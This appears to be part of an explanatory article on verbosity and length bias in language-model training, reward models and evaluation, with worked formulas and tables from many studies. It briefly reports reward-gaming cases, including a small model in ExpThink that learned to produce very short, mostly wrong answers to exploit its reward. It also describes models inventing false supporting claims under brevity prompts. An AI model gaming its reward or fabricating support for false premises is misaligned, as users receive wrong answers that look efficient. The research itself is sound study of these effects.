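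With the length term, answers stayed close to their original length, and their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, didn't change significantly at the same β. A developer could also keep answers short by raising β, but that restricts everything the model learns, not just the length of its answers. When Park and colleagues compared models with similar answer lengths, those trained with the length term and a low β had win rates up to 20 percent higher than those trained with a high β instead.

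The length term may work less well when developers repeat DPO in rounds, with the model generating new answers each time. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that both the length term and a simple length penalty had only a limited effect on length in that setting, though the paper's purpose was to promote a different method.

### Averaging over tokens

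Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the reward itself by dividing by length:

reward = (β / number of tokens) × log P(answer)

Without dividing by length, a 200-token answer with an average log probability of −0.5 would total −100, and a 100-token answer with the same average would total −50. If raters preferred the longer answer, training would have to raise its probability enormously just to make the totals equal. With the division, both start at −0.5. SimPO also needs no comparison with the starting model, and it requires the preferred answer's score to exceed the other's by a set margin.

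Removing the division made answers long and repetitive, and lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a model based on Mistral 7B from 21.5 to 11.9 percent. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. DPO was in between, at 0.59, because comparing each answer with the starting model cancels some of the effect of length.

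That correlation doesn't always lead to longer answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 1,899 characters per AlpacaEval answer before this training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0 percent to 40.3 percent with DPO and 44.7 percent with SimPO.

These results seem to contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose DPO models wrote twice as much. One likely reason is that Llama 3 8B Instruct was already a finished chat model that wrote long answers. Meng and colleagues also trained it on pairs of its own answers, so the preferred texts were closer to what it would have written without the training. SimPO doesn't guarantee a stable length either, since Gemma 2 9B's answers grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters.

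### Reward models that penalize long answers

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length by selecting their training data carefully. *One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, tested whether they had succeeded, using grade-school maths problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B generated a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model passes if it scores the correct solution higher than the incorrect one. A model with no preference for length should have the same pass rate with either version of the correct solution.

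| Reward model | Concise: original (%) | Verbose: original (%) | Concise: corrected (%) | Verbose: corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of about the same length. It scored 83.7 percent on the verbose solutions only because the correct solution was the longer one. The four newer models, by contrast, did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, chose the correct solution 84.9 percent of the time when it was concise but only 71.0 percent when it was verbose. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection during training. Some of the verbose rewrites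 may also have been worse explanations, which would justify a lower score, but not one below that of a wrong answer.

The correction in the last two columns works inside the reward model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average for concise ones. The result is a direction associated with length. They then removed the part of every activation that lies along it:

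corrected activations = activations − (activations · direction) × direction

The dot stands for the dot product, and the direction is scaled to a length of 1. For example, if the activations were just two numbers, (5, 2), and the direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 2). The final score then can't depend on that direction, whether the model had been rewarding longer answers or penalizing them.

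With the correction, the gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank from 13.9 to 3.1 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 25.0 to 6.4 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. DeBERTa's gap almost disappeared, but its accuracy was then slightly below chance on both versions, so it still could not judge the mathematics.

The practical benefit of the correction is less clear. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the reward models had to choose the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, the correction raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards, so the effect on answer length is unknown.

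### Teaching a model to read length requests

Most of these corrections try to make the reward independent of length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents another correction, questions that goal. People often prefer a thorough explanation to a vague one, and they sometimes ask for detail, so an accurate reward model's scores might still correlate somewhat with length.

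Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, address this by teaching the reward model to treat length as part of the request. An ordinary reward model compares two answers to one prompt. Theirs also compares two prompts for one answer:

P(prompt 1 fits better than prompt 2, given the answer) = logistic(reward with prompt 1 − reward with prompt 2)

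Suppose raters saw the prompt "Explain leap years" and preferred a 150-word answer to an 80-word one. The researchers' method creates a second prompt by adding a length requirement, such as "in at most 100 words". The 150-word answer breaks that limit, so it should score lower with the new prompt than with the original, while the 80-word answer meets it and should score higher. Developers can generate such examples automatically from existing preference data, without another language model.

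Each of these comparisons has the same answer on both sides, so a reward model can't succeed by scoring longer text higher. It has to check the answer's length against the request. Training also includes the original pairs, which teach the model what raters consider a good answer.

Cai and colleagues report that their reward models were more accurate than those trained with earlier corrections, including one that adds artificial pairs to the training data. Models trained with a DPO version of the method gave shorter answers than those trained with competing methods and won more comparisons on quality. They also followed length instructions better.

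### Length as a product choice

OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a "verbosity" setting that lets software developers adjust the length of answers. It can be low, medium or high, and the default is medium. The setting affects how much detail the model gives but doesn't impose a limit, according to OpenAI's help page on response length. A separate setting caps the number of tokens, and a third, "reasoning effort", controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it answers. A developer can therefore ask for long reasoning and a short visible answer.

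The default length also changes between releases. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, which also covers older models, describes GPT-5.6 as more concise by default than GPT-5.5. It warns that old instructions such as "Be concise" may now make answers too brief. It recommends instead telling the model what a short answer must keep, such as the conclusion, the supporting evidence and any important caveat. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were shorter than GPT-5.5's.

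OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model, as tending towards "detailed, formatted responses". In the same guide, OpenAI reports that Astra did better on several evaluations with far fewer output tokens. These can both be true because output tokens include the model's reasoning as well as the answer. But the tendency towards detail didn't show on HealthBench, where Astra's answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

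Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists response length among the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and between Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, but not among the changes from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* includes verbosity among the behaviours that most often need adjustment. According to a summary of that guide by the software vendor Noqta, lowering Opus 5's effort setting reduces its reasoning but doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer, so developers have to ask for brevity in the prompt.

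Google made a similar choice in late 2025. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes Gemini 3 as less verbose by default and tells developers to ask explicitly if they want a chattier style. Gemini 3 Pro was still far from the tersest model on YapBench.

Companies have also changed other aspects of their models' style in different directions. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed Arena votes and conversations from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's answers became easier to read over time while Anthropic's became more complex, according to readability measures based on word choice and sentence structure. Answers from OpenAI and Google also became more assertive, while the assertiveness of Anthropic's changed little.

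In a preliminary draft, Caoui found that voters valued complex language in maths and coding but tended to dislike it in practical advice. Caoui also estimated that tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44 to 47 percent of the growth in chatbots' value to users for practical advice between July 2024 and July 2025. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to adjust style even when a model's abilities stay the same.

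Caoui attributes such differences largely to decisions that developers make after a model has acquired its general knowledge, such as which example answers to train on and what to tell raters. The training experiments support this view. A reward based only on length, regardless of accuracy, changed how much a model wrote and how often AI judges preferred its answers. OpenAI's verbosity setting lets developers request brief or detailed answers from the same model without retraining it.

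A brief answer may leave out something the model knows, and forcing a model to be brief could make it less accurate on some tasks. But a change in answer length between two releases is not, by itself, evidence that the newer model knows more or less than the older one.

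## Whether concise models are more capable

Developers can train or prompt a model to write less, so brevity alone doesn't show that a model is capable. Ability could still affect length, because a more capable model may hedge less on factual questions and solve maths problems in fewer steps. The idea that concise models are more capable combines three separate questions: whether stronger models write shorter visible answers, whether making a model more concise improves or worsens its performance, and whether stronger models need fewer reasoning tokens.

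### Wordy answers as a sign of doubt

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) studied the wordy answers that models give even when told to be brief. They call this *verbosity compensation* and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. They gave 14 models questions from five datasets, using only questions with correct answers of one to three words. They told the models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could, and counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

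Verbose answers took several forms. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large" instead of giving the number. When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, another listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", apparently to cover several possibilities (the correct answer was bunny costumes). Other answers repeated the question or added details and formatting.

Zhang and colleagues scored answers by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Recall favours long answers, because extra words can add matches but never remove them. Even so, the verbose answers scored lower on average in every dataset:

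| Dataset | Recall of concise answers (%) | Recall of verbose answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper (research papers) | 62.8 | 42.4 |
| LongBench (facts from several documents) | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| NQ30 (a fact in the middle of 30 documents) | 54.6 | 45.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.8 | 53.1 |

The researchers also measured uncertainty in four of the models. For three open models, they used perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own tokens lower probabilities. For the fourth, a closed model, they generated several answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed. In all four, longer answers came with more uncertainty.

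One proposed explanation for verbose answers starts with the first token. When a model is confident, the token that begins the correct answer has a much higher probability than the others. When it is unsure, no informative token stands out, so the model may pick a safe one, such as a word from the question. A word like "Average" can't stand alone as an answer, so the model has to keep writing.

The extra words are more likely a result of the problem than its cause. Cutting "It is very large" to "Large" would make the answer shorter but no more useful.

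A remedy that the researchers tested suggests that the doubt comes mostly from the individual model rather than from the question. A weaker model answered first, and a stronger one replaced any verbose answer, so the final answer was verbose only if both models had been. With Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, this happened for 16 percent of questions, compared with about 15 percent expected if the two models' verbosity were unrelated. With two other pairs, it happened for 11 and 12 percent, compared with an expected 7, so some questions did make both models verbose. But in all three pairs, the stronger model answered concisely about two-thirds of the time when the weaker one had been verbose.

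### A wordier model can be more accurate

Verbosity may point to doubt about one answer without showing which of two models is better. The table gives averages over the five datasets for seven of the models, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results:

| Model | Verbose answers (%) | Recall, all answers (%) | Recall gap, concise minus verbose (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 13.6 | 49.2 | 13.5 |
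| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.2 | 54.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 59.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 64.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 44.9 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.7 | 49.5 | 13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.6 | 43.1 | 14.7 |

(The paper gives Mistral's average as 74 percent verbose, but its figures for the five datasets average 54.)

The three small models were verbose more often than the four larger ones, and most of them had lower recall, which is consistent with stronger models being more concise. Among the four larger models, however, the more accurate models were verbose more often. GPT-4o, the most accurate, was verbose more than twice as often as Llama 3 70B.

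Part of Llama's low recall comes from its small maximum input, which forced the researchers to cut off the longer texts. But GPT-4o also led on the exam questions, which needed no long text. Its verbose answers to those questions averaged 68.4 percent recall, while Llama 3 70B's concise answers averaged 61.6 percent.

The gap between concise and verbose answers didn't reliably shrink in stronger models either. Zhang and colleagues divided each model's gap by its average recall and compared the result with the model's Chatbot Arena score. Across the five datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.09. They describe the negative correlations as strong, but with only 14 models, even one of −0.34 would arise by chance almost a quarter of the time.

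The length of an answer is most informative when compared with the lengths of the same model's other answers. If a model normally answers factual questions in five words but writes 40 for one of them, the user has some reason to check that answer. The user can't infer anything about a model's confidence from a 40-word answer if the model always writes that much.

The experiment covered only questions with very short answers, and its models were from 2024 or earlier. More recent results don't show a consistent link between ability and short visible answers. The most concise model on YapBench was from 2023, and Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher raw score on HealthBench than GPT-6 Astra despite writing much longer answers.

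### Making one model write less

Comparing a model's shorter answers with its own longer ones removes the effect of differences in knowledge and training between models. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tested five models on three sets of maths problems with 31 prompts, most of which asked for shorter reasoning. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote all their reasoning in the visible answer, so a prompt that shortened the answer also shortened the reasoning.

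These are some of GPT-4o's results, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

| Prompt | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MMLU-Pro Math (multiple choice) | MATH-500 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step (default) | 92.8% (266) | 80.8% (585) | 72.8% (634) |
| Be concise | 96.6% (190) | 80.4% (415) | 71.6% (505) |
| Only use numbers or equations | 97.4% (76) | 79.4% (221) | 68.4% (272) |
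| Abbreviate words | 95.0% (97) | 74.2% (275) | 72.0% (416) |
| Only give the final answer | 70.0% (30) | 41.8% (9) | 55.6% (116) |

Prompting GPT-4o to use only numbers in its working raised its accuracy on the grade-school problems by 4.6 points and cut its token use by 71 percent, but the same prompt lowered its accuracy on the competition problems by 4.4 points. Accuracy fell sharply on all three problem sets when the model answered without any working.

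The grade-school gain amounts to 23 more correct answers out of 500, too many to be due to chance. But brevity may not have improved GPT-4o's mathematics. The numbers-only prompt lowered the accuracy of the other four models on the same problems by 1 to 6.6 points. With the default prompt, GPT-4o also scored slightly below the smaller GPT-4o mini's 94.6 percent. Something other than mathematical ability may have lowered GPT-4o's default score. For example, the test required every answer to end with a line in a set format, and GPT-4o may have broken that format more often in longer answers.

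Some prompts did much more harm, and no single instruction was best for every model. Telling GPT-4o mini to abbreviate words lowered its accuracy on the grade-school problems from 94.6 to 72.8 percent, though it still used 121 tokens per answer. On the competition problems, the numbers-only prompt lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 74.8 to 63.8 percent, while "Be concise" raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 55.4 to 67.0 percent.

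Overall, Lee and colleagues found that the length of the working mattered more than its form. When they plotted accuracy against tokens, most prompts fell close to one curve for each model and set of problems, whether the working was in bullet points, equations or Chinese. To explain the curve, they propose that each question has a *token complexity*, the smallest number of tokens in which a given model can solve it:

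answer is correct if tokens used ≥ token complexity; otherwise it is wrong

Suppose three questions have token complexities of 20, 60 and 200. A model that writes 300 tokens for each can cut its answers to 210 tokens without losing accuracy. At 100 tokens it fails the third question, and at 10 tokens it fails all three. Mild compression can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even when severe compression greatly reduces it.

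On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with prompts that produced more than about 53 tokens and failed with those that produced fewer, with two exceptions among 31 prompts. Across all models and problem sets, the best threshold for each question matched 90 to 97 percent of the results. That figure overstates the evidence, because each threshold was chosen to fit the same results it was scored on. On easy questions, which a model solves with nearly every prompt, a rule that always predicted success would also do well. The threshold rule also implies that extra tokens never lower accuracy, so it can't explain why GPT-4o did better with 76 tokens than with 266.

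### What a request for brevity can remove

The answer to a maths problem fits in a few characters, but other questions rest on a false assumption that a good reply has to reject. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, included such questions in its Phare benchmark. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. There was no such plan, but a model can answer "Italy" and invent a secret agreement to support that answer.

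In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions that test resistance to misinformation, with either a neutral instruction or a request for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several wordings of each instruction and had three AI judges vote on every reply. The requests for brevity made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 percent.

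In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's first account of the results, Dora (2025) suggests that a rebuttal usually takes more words than a false answer. That is plausible, but a rebuttal can be as short as "None, that story is satire." A request for a brief answer may also lead the model to treat the question as needing only a name. Researchers could test this by asking for a brief reply that corrects any false assumption. If accuracy recovered at the same length, lack of space would not be the main cause.

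The experiment included only models without separate reasoning. A reasoning model could in principle identify the false assumption in its reasoning tokens, then correct it in one line. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that users stated outright, but no better at resisting subtle false assumptions. This version included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Berenstein gives no results for requests for brevity, so it is unclear whether such requests affect reasoning models in the same way.

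Brevity can also make a model seem less competent. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5-mini and two small open models to be concise, then had an AI judge compare each reply with one from the same model without that instruction. The judge rated the concise reply more expert in only 25.6 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2 percent. Telling the models to be "efficient" also shortened their replies, but the judge rated these more expert in 37.8 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 33.8 percent.

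These results show only how the replies seemed to the judge, since Cho and colleagues didn't check whether the concise ones were less accurate. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and they didn't correct for length, so verbosity bias may explain part of the difference. The judge seems to have treated expertise and conciseness almost as opposites. When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B to be both concise and expert, its win rate for expertise rose from 28 to 71 percent, but its win rate for conciseness fell from 81 to 48 percent, which means the judge rated these replies no more concise than ordinary ones.

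The effect of a brevity prompt depends on what the model leaves out. GPT-4o could drop the words between its equations and still solve grade-school math problems. But in Feiglin and colleagues' experiment, a similar prompt turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's full answers into partial ones. Such a prompt doesn't change what a model knows, so the shorter answers and lower score don't mean that the model is less capable.

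### How much reasoning a stronger model needs

Reasoning tokens could be more closely linked to ability, because generating them is part of how a model solves a problem. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with a theoretical model and found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

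A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model splits a problem into n equal steps and must get every step right. At each step it has a 1 percent chance of a careless slip, plus a chance of failing because the step is too big. Let this second chance be 1/n² for a weak model and a quarter of that for a strong one:

P(solved) = (1 − 0.01 − difficulty / n²)ⁿ

Here "difficulty" is 1 for the weak model and 0.25 for the strong one.

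| Steps | Weak model solves the problem | Strong model solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 88% |
| 20 | 78% | 81% |
| 40 | 65% | 66% |

Using too few steps makes each one too difficult, but with too many, careless slips add up. The strong model can manage bigger steps, so of the lengths shown, it does best with 5 steps and the weak model with 10.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different theory, in which the best depth of reasoning is inversely proportional to how much of a task's underlying complexity the model's internal states capture. If a larger model captures twice as much, it needs half the depth. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also found a length at which accuracy peaked, across ten tasks and varied models. But the 2026 study found no clear best length on its most difficult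 competition problems, although reasoning for too long still lowered accuracy.

These results concern the best length for a model, which may differ from the length it actually uses. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, compared actual lengths for more than 80 open models on four sets of competition problems, and found the opposite pattern: more capable models reasoned for longer. They adapted a method from educational testing that uses both a student's answers and response times. It gives each model an ability, estimated mainly from its correct and incorrect answers, and a speed, estimated from the length of its reasoning:

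log(reasoning length) = typical length for the question − sensitivity × speed + random variation

The method also estimates the correlation between ability and speed. Models with more ability were slower on all four sets.

Both findings can be true. Xu and colleagues note that developers trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to produce longer reasoning to improve performance. In a varied collection of models, those that reason at length may therefore be the ones with this training, which are also better at maths. A stronger model could still need less reasoning than a weaker one with similar training. The 80 models differ in age, size and training, so the correlation can't show how reasoning length would change if only ability changed.

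When Xu and colleagues rank models, their method slightly raises its estimate of a model's ability if the model reasons at length, because longer reasoning goes with higher ability in their data. A developer could exploit this by padding its model's reasoning.

When a model attempts the same question several times, the attempts with longer reasoning are often less accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared picking attempts by length with picking one at random. Picking the attempt with the shortest reasoning raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points on maths benchmarks, and picking the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. As with verbosity compensation, the extra length may be a symptom of a mistake. A model that has made one may keep writing as it tries to recover, so stopping it sooner wouldn't necessarily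 produce the right answer.

Some of the extra reasoning seems unnecessary. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models write less on easier problems but still tend to overthink. The researchers also trained a model to prefer its own shorter responses, without telling it which ones were correct. Its responses became shorter and it kept most of its accuracy, which suggests that developers can adjust the length of reasoning as a matter of style, as they can with visible answers.

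### Accuracy per thousand tokens

Researchers sometimes combine accuracy and token use in one number. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, call theirs "intelligence per token":

accuracy per 1,000 tokens = accuracy in percent / (average tokens / 1,000)

One score divides the percentage of problems a model solves by the thousands of tokens it uses per problem. A model that solves 80 percent of problems with 4,000 tokens each scores 20. If it halves its tokens and keeps its accuracy, it scores 40. But a model that solves only 20 percent of problems with 500 tokens each also scores 40.

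Bian and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems concisely, keeping a record of the shortest correct solution so far for each problem. A correct solution earned full reward if it was at most 10 percent longer than the record, and half the reward if it was longer. A wrong solution earned nothing. In one version for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, they removed the half reward, so correct solutions over the 10 percent limit also earned nothing. That model learned to write very short and mostly wrong answers.

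| Model | AIME 2024: accuracy (tokens) | MATH-500: accuracy (tokens) | Accuracy per 1,000 tokens, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no reward for long solutions | 7.9% (1,510) | 43.6% (314) | 61.4 |
| 1.5B, half reward for long solutions | 28.8% (5,350) | 82.2% (1,417) | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 61.7% (11,904) | 93.0% (5,315) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, half reward for long solutions | 65.6% (4,581) | 94.2% (756) | 51.0 |

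The model in the first row has the lowest accuracy on both benchmarks but the highest ratio. The trained Qwen3-8B has a lower ratio, although it solves eight times as many problems on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

Leaving out the reasoning has an even larger effect. By the same formula, GPT-4o would score 138 on MMLU-Pro Math with Lee and colleagues' default prompt and about 4,600 when it gave only the final answer, although its accuracy fell by almost half. The ratio is higher for ten easy problems solved briefly than for one hard problem solved at length, even if the user needs the hard one.

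Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, use an *Overthinking Score* instead. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and token efficiency. With both on a scale from 0 to 1:

Overthinking Score = 2 × accuracy × efficiency / (accuracy + efficiency)

A higher score is better, despite the name. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't make up for very low accuracy by being terse. One with an accuracy of 0.10 and a perfect efficiency of 1 scores only 0.18. But a terse model can still outscore a more accurate one. A model with an accuracy of 0.60 and an efficiency of 0.95 scores 0.74, while one with an accuracy of 0.95 and an efficiency of 0.50 scores 0.66. The formula weights accuracy and efficiency equally, which may suit a tool for sorting emails but not one for checking drug doses.

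Srivastava and colleagues tested 53 models on 14 basic maths tasks. Reasoning models generated about 18 times as many tokens as other models and were sometimes less accurate. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not improve the accuracy of GPT-5 or OpenAI's o-series models. On tasks this easy, a high token count may show only that someone set the reasoning effort too high. The reasoning models' accuracy also dropped by up to 36 percent when the researchers restricted their tokens.

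### When token use is informative

There is some evidence that more capable models need fewer tokens. Lee and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku on the grade-school problems. With the default prompt, the two models had similar accuracy (97 and 95 percent) and average length (200 and 212 tokens). But Sonnet's average token complexity was 17.9, while Haiku's was 42.4, meaning Sonnet could solve the problems in less than half as many tokens. This difference in ability appeared only when the researchers pushed both models to write less.

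Like other measures of efficiency, token complexity can mislead when models differ in accuracy. Problems a model never solves count as zero tokens in the average, so a model that fails the longest problems looks more efficient. Sonnet and Haiku can be compared fairly because they solved almost the same share of problems.

The evidence for style tuning is stronger for ordinary token use. Bian and colleagues' training cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on MATH-500 by 86 percent but raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points. The two versions are the same size and started with the same knowledge, though a buyer comparing them might take the concise one for a much more advanced model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on several evaluations with far fewer output tokens, which could reflect greater ability, training of this kind, or both.

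To learn something about ability from token use, evaluators need to compare models on the same tasks and at similar accuracy. For two versions of one model, it also makes sense to use the same effort setting. Between companies, identical names for settings can mislead, because one company's "high" may allow far more reasoning than another's. These invented results show the problem:

| Effort setting | Model P: accuracy (tokens) | Model Q: accuracy (tokens) |
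|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% (2,000) | 70% (3,000) |
| Medium | 70% (5,000) | 76% (8,000) |
| High | 75% (12,000) | 78% (20,000) |

Model Q reaches 70 percent accuracy with 3,000 tokens, while Model P needs 5,000. At medium effort, Q also beats P's best result with a third fewer tokens. P still looks more efficient at any given setting, because Q uses more tokens and has a lower accuracy per 1,000 tokens. An evaluator who ran each model at only one setting would miss Q's advantage, so it is better to run both at several settings and compare how many tokens each needs for a given accuracy.

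This kind of comparison requires scores and token counts for rival models at several settings, so a single total, such as Artificial Analysis's figure of 110 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, isn't enough. Tokenizers also differ, and evaluators can't recount hidden reasoning in a common unit. A 20 percent difference in reasoning tokens could therefore come from the tokenizer alone, though an 80 percent difference probably would not.

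Comparing how many tokens models use is most useful on tests that they have almost mastered, where accuracy no longer separates them. A model that needs fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy may well be more capable, but it may also have been trained on similar problems. For example, two versions of Qwen3-8B had nearly equal accuracy on MATH-500, and the difference in their token use came from training on maths problems. To find out whether an efficient model is more capable in general, evaluators would have to test it on kinds of problems that its developers didn't train it to solve briefly.
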